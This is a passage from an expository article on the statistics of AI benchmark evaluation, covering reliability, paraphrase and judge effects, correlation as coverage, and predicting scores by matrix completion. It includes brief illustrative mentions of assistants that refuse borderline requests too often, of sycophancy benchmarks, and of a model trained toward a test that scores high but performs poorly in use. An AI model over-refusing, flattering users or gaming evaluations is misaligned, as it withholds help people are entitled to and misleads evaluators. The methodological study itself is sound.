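and an evaluator can estimate the three parts separately. Software is at least easier to retest than schoolchildren, though there are traps here too. Anand discovered that the service through which he sent his requests was storing answers and returning the stored copy. At first, 99.8% of his repeat measurements were identical to the character, and repeat-run noise appeared to be zero.

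### The interaction in safety benchmarks

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, applied this analysis to AI safety tests. The study tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user, and whether the model refuses the right requests. Each model answered both directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored responses. The reliability analysis used only five of the models because the sixth had no valid results on flattery.

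The model-by-benchmark interaction accounted for about 58.8% of the random variance, so which model looked safest depended heavily on which kind of safety the benchmark tested. $G$ for the composite score was 0.251, and Gringras projects that it would rise to 0.51 with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks. The simple formula gives nearly the same answer, ignoring the scaffolds. A $G$ of 0.251 with four benchmarks implies an interaction about twelve times as large as $V_m$, so twelve benchmarks would give a $G$ of about 0.5, and reaching 0.8 would take almost fifty.

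The last figure, 0.251, is too uncertain to plan a suite around. Its 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, as one would expect from five models. Leaving out the flattery benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, while a method that can use the sixth model's incomplete results gives 0.37. Gringras concludes that a single safety score shouldn't decide whether to deploy a model. That seems right as a matter of caution, but the data are too limited to show whether such a score is reliable.

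Each of these benchmarks contained at least 500 cases, so the interaction remains after averaging over hundreds of items. Five hundred more questions about flattery would measure flattery more precisely without showing much about social bias. (How far whole benchmarks correlate with one another is a separate question.)

Averaging over models can also hide an interaction between scaffold and model. The "map-reduce" scaffold splits a question into sub-questions, has the model answer each one separately and then combines the answers. It changed the models' average score on the flattery benchmark by only 0.2 percentage points, but on the same items Claude Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points worse at resisting flattery and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better.

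### What a hundred paraphrases are worth

The formula for $G$ assumes that the $n$ items are independent draws from the pool. Many suites aren't built that way, because it is much easier to write a hundred versions of one scenario than to think of a hundred scenarios. Statisticians handle this with the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry as much information as the related items actually used. For $n$ items in clusters of $m$ related items each,

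$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between results within a cluster, or equivalently the share of the item-to-item variation that related items have in common. If $r$ is 0, every item counts in full. If $r$ is 1, a whole cluster counts as one item, since anyone who knows the first result knows the rest.

Suppose a suite has 100 items, counting each paraphrase as an item, and $r=0.8$. If all 100 are paraphrases of one situation, the denominator is $1+99\times0.8=80.2$, and the suite is worth about 1.25 independent items. More paraphrases would add almost nothing, because one situation can never be worth more than $1/r=1.25$ independent items. If the 100 items are five paraphrases each of 20 situations, the denominator is 4.2 and the suite is worth about 24 independent items.

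This affects a single model's score as well as rankings. A score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way on 100 independent items, and about twenty on 24. With the equivalent of 1.25 independent items, the score is almost no help in predicting how the model would do in other situations.

Test designers have traditionally wanted items that agree with one another, because a test ranks people more reliably when the same people tend to do well on all its items. This preference seems to conflict with the effective sample size, which falls as items agree more.

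Two items can agree for different reasons. With the earlier values $V_m=1$ and $V_{mi}=4$, if 3.2 of the 4 belongs to the situation and 0.8 to the particular wording, then $r$ is 0.8. Two items about different situations share only $V_m$, so their correlation across models is $1/5$, or 0.2. Two paraphrases of one situation also share each model's particular strength or weakness in that situation, so their correlation is $4.2/5$, or 0.84. Agreement between items about different situations comes from general differences between the models, which will also show up in new situations. Most of the agreement between paraphrases is specific to the one situation they describe.

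The table applies this to three suites of 100 items. The third column gives the reliability of the ranking if someone rewrites the items but keeps the same situations, and the last column gives the reliability for new situations.

| Suite | Effective number of items | Reliability, same situations reworded | $G$ for new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 situation, 100 paraphrases | 1.25 | 0.998 | 0.24 |
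| 20 situations, 5 paraphrases each | 24 | 0.993 | 0.86 |
| 100 situations, 1 wording each | 100 | 0.992 | 0.96 |

If a developer checked these suites by rewording their items, all three rankings would be almost perfectly repeatable, and the worst suite's ranking would be slightly more repeatable than the others. Consistency within a suite is therefore evidence of coverage only if the items come from different situations. For school tests, Shavelson and colleagues similarly recommend handling variation between tasks by sampling more tasks from the subject rather than making the tasks more alike.

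Choosing items for how well they separate models can also distort estimates of how often the models fail. Anand kept the candidate items on which systems' scores varied most. In a small pilot, this raised the variance between systems from 0.0027 to 0.6958, although the two sets of items also differed in size. The method makes sense for ranking, but if the shop dropped every message that all assistants handle well, it would badly overestimate how often an assistant fails, because the easy messages are part of normal use.

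The value of 0.8 for $r$ is only an illustration, and evaluators have to estimate $r$ for each suite. At $r=0.2$, the 100 paraphrases would be worth nearly five independent items. Published benchmarks also contain related items. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found that models' results were correlated across test prompts in a non-random way, partly because some prompts were similar in meaning and partly because they triggered the same failures. Taking these correlations into account could change the ranking of models on major benchmarks. The second cause makes it hard to define clusters in advance, since prompts that look unrelated can still trigger the same failure.

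### Wording

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Sclar and colleagues that formatting choices alone could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If swings that large were typical, a score from a single format would mean very little.

Newer models do better, but how much better depends on the kind of change. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in well-known benchmarks without changing the right answers. For each kind of change, they took the worst variant and averaged the drop in accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, while typos, odd spacing and similar damage to words lowered it by 6.5. GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, dropped by 5.7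 and 9.3 points respectively. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, dropped by 21.6 points when they added extra characters at the beginning and end of the prompt. The paraphrases may have been unusually gentle, because another language model wrote them and may have tidied up the language. A single change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

A stable average doesn't imply that individual answers are stable. If a paraphrase turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score stays the same, but the result on one wording of an item becomes a less reliable predictor of the result on another. Romanou and colleagues measure this by splitting the variation in a model's results into differences between items and differences between versions of the same item. For some models, differences between versions made up as much as half of the total. That figure is an upper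 bound on the effect of changing an item's form, because they ran each version once and some answers would have changed on a rerun.

Messing reports a much smaller figure. On 200 MMLU questions, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the instructions. All wording effects combined accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%. The two results are compatible because Romanou and colleagues' figure describes single answers and includes typos, whereas Messing's describes an average in which most of the flips on individual questions have cancelled out.

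Messing's small figure also depends on what counts as the same question. He excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because it no longer asked for the same kind of answer. Many responses to it ran on until they were cut off. If he had kept it and marked those cut-off responses wrong, the share due to wording would have been 70%. Excluding it was reasonable, but a user might well forget the same instruction, so a suite meant to cover careless users would need that wording.

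Changing the form of the answer has large effects too. Gringras found that switching the same items between multiple choice and open-ended answers changed measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points on most of the benchmarks. On the flattery items, GPT-5.2 scored highest in one format and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. He scored the two formats differently, so some of the difference between formats may come from the scoring. Shavelson and colleagues found something similar with schoolchildren. They tested the same science tasks by observation, lab notebook, computer simulation and short written answers, and the average correlation between any two methods was only 0.42.

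### Repeat runs

Even with the item and the wording fixed, a model may answer differently the next time. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by asking 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote the request in ten ways and ran each version 100 times on each model. They used an automatic scorer to rate the ideas' originality and counted the ideas in each answer.

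| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12% | 11% |
| Repeat runs | 11% | 34% |

The 36% for prompts does not measure sensitivity to paraphrase, because five of the ten versions used deliberate techniques, such as giving the model a creative persona or an example to follow, and only four made minor changes such as new phrasing or spelling errors. The figures for repeat runs are more useful here. Haase and colleagues warn that an evaluator who runs each prompt once can easily mistake the variation between runs for an effect of the prompt or the model.

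Repeating a prompt reduces only the noise between runs. For the number of ideas, the shares in the table imply that one run of one prompt ranks the models with a reliability of about 0.54. Ten runs of that prompt raise it to 0.78, but no number of runs would take it past 0.83, because the interaction between model and prompt remains. These figures also come from a single task, so twelve thousand answers about a plastic bottle can't show whether a model that is inventive with bottles is also inventive with bricks.

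### Errors that more items do not reduce

Dividing by $n$ works only for errors that vary from item to item. If all items share an instruction template, its effect on a model is the same throughout the suite, and averaging over more items does not reduce it. The same is true of the effect of a shared judge (a language model that grades the answers).

Anand works out the consequence. Let $V_{mj}$ be the variance that arises because judges disagree about which systems are better. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, $G$ can't rise above

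$$\frac{V_m}{V_m+V_{mj}}.$$

For MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts, he puts this ceiling at 0.60 if the judge is drawn from a panel of nine that includes a deliberately weak one, and at 0.80 if it is drawn only from the panel's six current models. The low ceiling comes mostly from asking judges to score answers on a scale. When judges picked the better of two answers, the ceiling rose to 0.986, although an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second.

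Ignoring shared errors makes the results of large suites look more precise than they are. In simulated evaluations of chatbot answers, Messing used one judge and one wording per evaluation and computed the usual 95% confidence interval for each. With 100 comparisons, the intervals were about right. With 2,000, they contained the average over all his judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra comparisons had narrowed them around a result specific to one judge and wording.

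All items in a run also share a scaffold. Messing reanalyzed results for 17 models under six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents. The leaderboard's published intervals, which reflect only repeat runs of the same tasks, do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once he allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

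## Coverage as correlation with other results

Under one definition, a suite covers a target to the extent that models' results on the suite correlate with their results in the target situations. An evaluator can check this by collecting both sets of results for several models and seeing whether the models that do better on the suite also do better in the target situations. The check is needed because a suite can rank models the same way every time and still rank them differently from how they would rank in use.

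*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict what happens when a company changes something. It also reports scores for 12 models on changes that real companies had made. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.92. The same five models led both rankings and the same three came last, but the model ranked second on the benchmark was fifth on the real changes.

### Three ways to compute it

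Suppose four assistants score 50, 60, 70 and 80% on the shop's suite, and handle 40, 50, 45 and 65% of messages correctly in use. The averages are 65 and 50. The suite scores differ from their average by −15, −5, 5 and 15, and the results in use by −10, 0, −5 and 15. Multiplying these differences pair by pair and adding them up gives 350. The squared differences add up to 500 for the suite and 350 for use, so the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

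$$r=\frac{350}{\sqrt{500\times350}}\approx0.84.$$

Spearman's $\rho$ replaces the scores with ranks. From lowest to highest, the assistants rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on the suite and 1, 3, 2, 4 in use. If $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $j$, and there are $k$ models and no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{k(k^2-1)}=1-\frac{12}{60}=0.8.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ compares how the two lists order each pair of models. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so $\tau=(5-1)/6\approx0.67$. This is the easiest of the three measures to interpret because $\tau$ converts directly to the share of wrongly ordered pairs. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) gives that share as $(1-\tau)/2$, which is one in six here.

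Pearson's $r$ suits benchmarks whose scores have a roughly linear relation, for example if every ten-point gain on one comes with an eight-point gain on the other. However, *MedGUIDE* (2025) warns that it is sensitive to outliers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses ranks because scores flatten out as models approach the top of a benchmark, which makes the relation between an old benchmark and a new one nonlinear.

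### Representative or redundant?

Researchers take a high correlation between a suite's results and other results as a sign that the suite is representative, but they take a high correlation between two parts of the same suite as a sign that one of them is redundant.

Developers most commonly validate a new benchmark by checking its agreement with established ones, according to *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024). For example, *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests models in simulated worlds with many agents, correlates positively with several measures of real-world forecasting, and the paper presents this as support for using the benchmark as a proxy for forecasting ability.

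Low correlations are harder to interpret. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) introduces AutumnBench, which tests whether models can learn how an environment works by interacting with it. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the ability carries over to software engineering. The correlation with AIME, a mathematics competition, was only 0.26, which the researchers had expected because competition mathematics relies on other abilities. One part of AutumnBench had weak or negative correlations with every outside benchmark, which the paper attributes to a skill the others don't test. Each explanation is plausible, but together they would let almost any correlation count in the benchmark's favour. *RehearsalBench* avoided this problem by setting five criteria for agreement in advance.

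Correlation with an older benchmark also can't show that the new one is better. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a cleaned-up benchmark may stay highly correlated with the original because removing bad items leaves the models' relative advantages unchanged.

As for redundancy, benchmarks can correlate highly without sharing much content. Epoch AI compared 15 or 17 benchmarks (it gives both numbers) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, which is a small difference given how little coding problems have in common with mathematics problems. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a $\tau$ of 0.99 between two sets of olympiad mathematics problems, but also 0.80 between IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions exactly, and EQ-Bench,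 which tests their understanding of emotions.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, used correlations to estimate how many benchmarks for AI agents are worth running. They ran eight models, each with two scaffolds, on 54 benchmarks. They started with the benchmark that correlated least with the others on average, then repeatedly added the one whose highest absolute rank correlation with any benchmark already chosen was lowest. The first 12 all had absolute correlations below 0.7 with one another. SWE-bench Verified came thirteenth, with a highest correlation of 0.70, and every remaining benchmark correlated at 0.7 or above with at least one of those chosen. They conclude that about 12 well-chosen benchmarks capture most of the independent information.

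The number 12 is less reliable than it looks. This procedure favours noisy benchmarks, and a benchmark that returned random numbers would probably be among its first choices. Its actual first choice, CodePDE, has only five tasks, and two of the other eleven have eight and ten. The analysis also uses only 16 sets of results, from eight models. With 16 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9, and with eight the interval is about 0 to 0.94.

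A correlation of 0.7 is also too low for one benchmark to replace another. Let $a$ be the correlation between benchmarks A and B, and $b$ the correlation between A and results in use. B's own correlation with use must lie between

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.7, this range runs from −0.02 to 1, so an evaluator who drops B as redundant may be dropping a useless benchmark or a perfect one. If both are 0.9, the range is 0.62 to 1, and dropping B is much safer. Two parts of a suite are fully interchangeable for this purpose only when they correlate almost perfectly, and even then an evaluator can't tell from that correlation whether either one represents the target.

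*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compares the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks of the spatial and visual skills that robots need. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.487, and only two pairs exceeded 0.8. One of these pairs tests pointing, which means giving the position of an object or a free space in an image, so a plain average over the 12 benchmarks counts pointing twice. Merging each of the two pairs into a single column moved 22 of the 51 models by three or more places in the ranking. GPT-4o rose nine places, and MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model for robots, fell nine.

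The paper doesn't claim that the new ranking is correct. Whether pointing deserves one share of the average or two depends on how much pointing the robot will do, which is the weighting problem from content coverage. The paper also acknowledges that a benchmark may be hard to predict from the others because it is noisy, not because it tests something distinct. None of the 12 benchmarks measures success on a physical system, so the audit measures redundancy but not representativeness.

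### Explained variance and ranking

Correlation has a better claim to measure coverage than these difficulties suggest. Its square is the share of the variation in one set of results that the best straight-line forecast from the other explains:

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_j(y_j-\hat y_j)^2}{\sum_j(y_j-\bar y)^2}.$$

For the shop's four assistants, the best line is $\hat y=50+0.7(x-65)$, which gives forecasts of 39.5, 46.5, 53.5 and 60.5. Their squared errors total 105. Ignoring the suite and forecasting the average of 50 for every assistant would give a total of 350. Using the suite therefore removes 70% of the squared error. This fraction is $r^2=0.70$, so correlation is one form of predictability.

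This approach is also enough for ranking models, where only the order of the scores matters. It doesn't require anyone to list kinds of situation or decide whether two messages are of the same kind. *RehearsalBench* found that its ranking ordered pairs of models correctly more often than two cheaper alternatives did. Ranking models by price was right for 67% of pairs, and LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, was right for 60% of the pairs it could rank.

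$r^2$ measures the reduction in squared error, so a correlation of 0.7 reduces the typical error by only 29%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 56%. A more serious problem is that the line was fitted to the same results it is supposed to forecast. If the shop forecasts each assistant's result from a line fitted to the other three, and compares the error with that from using the other three's average as the forecast, the reduction in squared error falls from 70% to 36%. With only two models whose scores differ, $r$ is always 1 or −1, whatever the suite contains.

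### When correlation and prediction disagree

Suppose four models fail on 1, 2, 3 and 4% of a suite's items and on 11, 12, 13 and 14% of cases in use. The correlation is exactly 1. Yet a firm that tolerates a 5% failure rate would approve all four models on the suite results, and all four would fail more than twice as often as it allows. Adding ten points to every suite result would fix the forecasts, but only if the gap is the same for the next model. (On a logarithmic scale, which OpenAI uses for the correlation in its deployment simulation, a gap that multiplied every rate by ten would be equally invisible.)

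Gaps like this occur between real benchmarks. The two pointing benchmarks in the physical AI audit have a rank correlation of 0.86, but the models average 30% on one and 42% on the other. Either benchmark may be able to replace the other for ranking models, but clearly not for estimating how often a model points to the right place.

Conversely, a suite can predict well despite a correlation of zero. For example, three assistants might refuse 10, 20 and 30% of the borderline requests in a suite and draw complaints from 5, 1 and 5% of customers. The first refuses too little and gives bad advice, while the third annoys customers by refusing too much. Both $r$ and $\rho$ are zero, although the refusal rate determines the complaint rate exactly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' formula for propensities would predict this pattern, since it places success between a lower and an upper limit. Some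 curve fits any three points, however, so an evaluator would need more models to be confident of the pattern.

If every model fails on 2% of the suite and 2% of cases in use, the suite predicts the failure rate in use exactly, but the correlation is undefined because the models don't vary and the formula divides zero by zero. If the models vary only slightly, the correlation mostly reflects noise.

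This matters for safety tests, where developers hope that every model will do well. In Shi and colleagues' study, the average score on StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, was 0.92 out of 1. Judged by correlation, StrongReject was one of the 12 independent benchmarks. But Shi and colleagues also predicted each benchmark's scores from scores on the others, a method that falls under the next definition of coverage. The median error on StrongReject was only 0.03, and they listed it among the most redundant benchmarks. BFCL and Reasoning Gym also appear on both lists. A benchmark can be on both because scores that are close together are easy to predict but hard to rank.

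For the same reason, Shi and colleagues had to exclude 731 of the 6,627 tasks from their task-level analysis, because every combination of model and scaffold got the same score on each one. Such tasks can't contribute to a correlation, but any estimate of how often a model succeeds should still include them.

### The choice of models

A suite's correlation with other results depends on which models are included. In an earlier example, three models scored 89, 90 and 91 on a suite and succeeded 90, 91 and 89% of the time in use, giving a correlation $r$ of −0.5. Adding an old model that scores 20 on the suite and succeeds 20% of the time raises $r$ to 0.999, but the suite is no better at choosing among the three good models. The rank correlation rises less, from −0.5 to 0.4, which is a good reason to report it alongside $r$.

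Progress over time can produce the same effect on a larger scale. The table gives invented scores for two models from each of three generations.

| Generation | Suite scores | Success in use |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |
| Middle | 40, 50 | 50, 40 |
| Newest | 70, 80 | 80, 70 |

The correlation $r$ is 0.92 across all six models but −1 within each generation, so a customer who uses the suite to choose between the two newest models will pick the worse one.

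Epoch AI gives as a main caveat to its own figures that correlations depend on how widely the compared models differ in ability. METR's time-horizon benchmark, which estimates how long a task models can complete, has results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench includes only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns that the models with published results aren't a random selection, and that some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true one from about −0.4 to 0.98.

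One remedy is to remove the effect of general capability from both the suite and the target. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with general capability and they have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated general capability from nine benchmarks that don't test spatial skills. This estimate had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the main factor behind the 12 physical AI benchmarks. After they removed the effect of general capability, the average correlation between those 12 benchmarks fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs with a correlation above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6. The two pointing benchmarks still had a correlation of 0.80, so they seem to share a specific skill.

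A suite said to cover something specific should therefore predict it better than a general leaderboard does. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* calls this incremental validity and applies the same requirement to tests of common sense. Even a correlation of 0.8 with results in use may be no higher than any test of general ability would achieve.

Noise works in the other direction. If $G_x$ and $G_y$ are the reliabilities of the results on the suite and in use, the correlation that an evaluator can expect to observe is roughly

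$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{G_xG_y}.$$

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, their observed correlation would be only 0.63 even if the underlying relation were perfect. Diddee and colleagues estimate this ceiling directly by drawing small random samples from a full benchmark and measuring how well the ranking on each sample matches the ranking on the whole. This gives a fair standard for judging a small set of items chosen some other way. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of methods for analysing tables, shows mathematically that disagreement between two independent benchmarks eventually shrinks exponentially as both grow, at a rate that depends only on the two models that are hardest to tell apart. A group of similar leading models can therefore keep agreement low even when both benchmarks are sound.

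The target may also contain too few cases. The correlation of 0.92 for *RehearsalBench* falls to 0.73 when two changes at US banks are excluded, and the models ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes were so close that small differences would change their order. The stated uncertainty is calculated as if the benchmark ranking were exact, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even 0.73 met the criterion that the designers had set in advance, but a reader who saw only the 0.92 would be too confident in the benchmark.

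*Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, another version of Perlitz and colleagues' paper, uses more than 40 benchmarks to show that methodological choices researchers often overlook can significantly change the measured agreement. The lack of a standard procedure for making these choices is therefore a problem.

### Training towards the test

A correlation measured on past models may not hold for the next one, particularly if its developer has trained it for the suite. For example, three models might score 60, 70 and 80 on the suite and succeed 30, 35 and 40% of the time in actual use. A fourth model, trained on problems very like those in the suite, scores 90 but succeeds in use only 32% of the time. The correlation drops from 1 to 0.33, and the suite now ranks the second-worst model first.

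Keeping the items secret may help, but perhaps not always. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI developers, evaluators, customers, funders and regulators. In the simulation, private benchmarks reduced the gap between scores and user satisfaction in most cases and widened it in a few. The paper presents the simulation, which assumes a mismatch between benchmarks and customers' needs, as a source of hypotheses.

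Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried a different remedy, preparing every model equally. They tested 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They then fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training examples and retested it on held-out questions. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ before and after fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better.

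| Rankings compared | Models as released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (general questions) and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Benchmarks and perplexity | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Fine-tuning increased agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. On average, it reduced the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders from 24% to 12%.

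Zhang and colleagues call the original rankings contradictory, whereas Epoch AI describes its median of 0.73 as a high degree of agreement. The two findings are almost the same, because a $\tau$ of 0.52 corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.71 for normally distributed scores. At this level of agreement, a strong common factor is visible, but about a quarter of the comparisons between models are still wrong.

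Two benchmarks may rank models differently because they require different abilities, or because some developers trained on material closer to one of them. The jump for the two mathematics benchmarks in the experiment suggests that differences in training explain much of their disagreement. An evaluator who kept both benchmarks because of their low correlation might have wrongly concluded that the disagreement came from what they test.

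Some of the agreement after fine-tuning probably reflects model size. The largest model has about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. A single factor, which rises with the computation used in training, explains 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, up from 70% before. Zhang and colleagues also left out six candidate benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. It isn't clear how rankings on those benchmarks would have compared.

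The new rankings are useful to a firm that plans to fine-tune a model for its own task. A firm that will use the model as released still needs the old rankings, and Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping both. Their method also requires training data, which many benchmarks no longer provide, and access that some commercial developers don't easily allow. The method is even less suitable for measuring propensities. For example, training every model to give honest answers before testing its honesty would change the tendency the test is meant to measure.

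## Coverage as the power to predict a model's other scores

A suite can also count as covering a wider set of tests if an evaluator can use its results to predict a model's scores on the rest of the set. Coverage in this sense depends on how close the predicted scores are to the actual ones, so ranking models correctly isn't enough.

People are interested in such predictions mainly because testing is expensive. Developers now report dozens of benchmark scores for a new model, and they run many of the same tests repeatedly during training. If five tests were enough to predict the other scores, developers could skip much of this work.

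### Two numbers per model

Imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. This is a score matrix, and most of its cells are empty because nobody runs every benchmark on every model. Matrix completion is a way to fill them, and film services have used it to guess how viewers would rate films they haven't seen. It works if the scores follow a simple pattern. In a matrix of rank 2, each model $m$ has two numbers, $g_m$ and $h_m$, each benchmark $b$ has two weights, $a_b$ and $c_b$, and every score is

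$$s_{mb}=a_b\,g_m+c_b\,h_m.$$

In this invented example, $g$ is roughly general ability and $h$ is a leaning towards practical work.

| Benchmark | Weights $a$, $c$ | Model P ($g=60$, $h=5$) | Model Q ($g=80$, $h=-5$) | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 1, 0 | 60 | 80 | 70 (measured) |
| Mathematics | 1, −1 | 55 | 85 | 60 (measured) |
| Coding | 0.8, 1 | 53 | 59 | 66 (predicted) |
| Agent tasks | 0.5, 2 | 40 | 30 | 55 (predicted) |

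The new model has taken only the first two tests. Its exam score gives $g=70$, and its mathematics score then gives $h=10$. These two values predict the other two scores. For agent tasks, the predicted score is $0.5\times70+2\times10=55$.

Real scores contain noise, and the weights can magnify it. If noise had lowered the mathematics score to 57, $h$ would be 13 and the forecast for agent tasks would be 61, six points too high. The evaluator also has to estimate the weights. One standard method, alternating least squares, starts with random weights and finds the model numbers that best fit the known scores. It then holds those numbers fixed, finds better weights, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. To check the result, the evaluator hides some known scores before fitting and compares them with the predictions.

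### BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) apply this to published scores in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. Their predictor, BenchPress, uses a matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 of the 11,172 cells filled (23.3%). They gathered the scores from developers' announcements and public leaderboards, then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight. The scores come from tests with different prompts, scaffolds and amounts of reasoning, so BenchPress predicts roughly the score someone would publish, which may differ from the result of a controlled test.

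BenchPress first converts each percentage $s$ to $\log(s/(100-s))$. On this scale a rise from 50 to 60% is as large as one from 90 to about 93%, which helps because scores bunch together near the top. It then puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and predicts

$$\hat x_{mb}=\bar x+(\bar x_m-\bar x)+(\bar x_b-\bar x)+u_{m1}v_{b1}+u_{m2}v_{b2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the overall average, $\bar x_m$ the model's average and $\bar x_b$ the benchmark's. The last two terms are the rank-2 part. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that two numbers largely determine a model's scores, but BenchPress strictly uses three, because each model also has its own average.

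They chose rank 2 because it gave the lowest error on hidden scores. Their other evidence for it is weaker. In blocks of the matrix with no gaps, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models, but the block with the most benchmarks (13) had only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so it isn't surprising that two explain most of the variation. The first factor broadly follows general capability, and the second separates benchmarks for long documents and coding from those for web search and competition mathematics.

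The main results are median errors in score points:

| Test | Known scores for each model | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Hide half of each model's scores | A random half | 4.6 |
| Five benchmarks chosen for accuracy | Up to five | 3.93 |
| Five benchmarks chosen from a cheap list | Up to five | 4.55 |
| 27 newly released models | One, at random | 9.20 |
| 27 newly released models | Five, at random | 4.83 |
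| 27 newly released models | Ten, at random | 2.57 |

The five chosen benchmarks are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). For the tests on new models, BenchPress used only data from models released earlier. The 27 new models range from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1.

Only the 4.6 figure measures error on hidden scores alone. The other tests include the scores BenchPress was given and count them as predictions with zero error. If every model had results on all five chosen benchmarks, 16% of the cells would have zero error by definition, and the median of 3.93 would be about the 40th percentile of errors on the scores it actually predicted. The effect is much larger with ten known scores. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the matrix, so ten of its errors are automatically zero and its median error is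 the smallest of the other eleven. Its reported error is 0.5 points, compared with 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 79 scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same matrix on which they measured the 3.93. They acknowledge this and advise choosing again whenever the matrix changes. They also conclude that the choice of benchmarks matters far more than their number, because random sets did much worse. That comparison is unfair because a random benchmark has a score for only about 23% of the models, so five of them provide little more than one score per model on average. Most developers, by contrast, report GPQA Diamond. Part of the chosen five's advantage may be that developers report them more often.

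Predicted scores correctly ordered 92.1% of pairs of models whose true scores were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of all pairs. They were less useful for finding the best models, since the predicted top tenth on a benchmark typically contained 72.4% of the true top tenth. An updated matrix from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, gave a median error of 4.43, so the main result doesn't depend on one set of models.

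### Hard scores and trust intervals

Some scores are much harder to predict than others. A benchmark's scores are harder to predict if they are widely spread, if few models have been tested on it, or if no other benchmark correlates closely with it. Shi and colleagues could predict StrongReject scores so accurately because those scores are close together. Predictions are also worse for weaker models, models without step-by-step reasoning, and models with few known scores or no similar model in the matrix. Removing every other benchmark on the same topic made no detectable difference, so predicting a mathematics score, for example, doesn't depend on having other mathematics scores.

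Of all the benchmarks, a safety suite was the least correlated with its closest match. That match was HumanEval, a set of coding problems, and the correlation was 0.62. Almost all the benchmarks measure capabilities, so even a very low overall error would be little evidence that anyone can predict propensities well.

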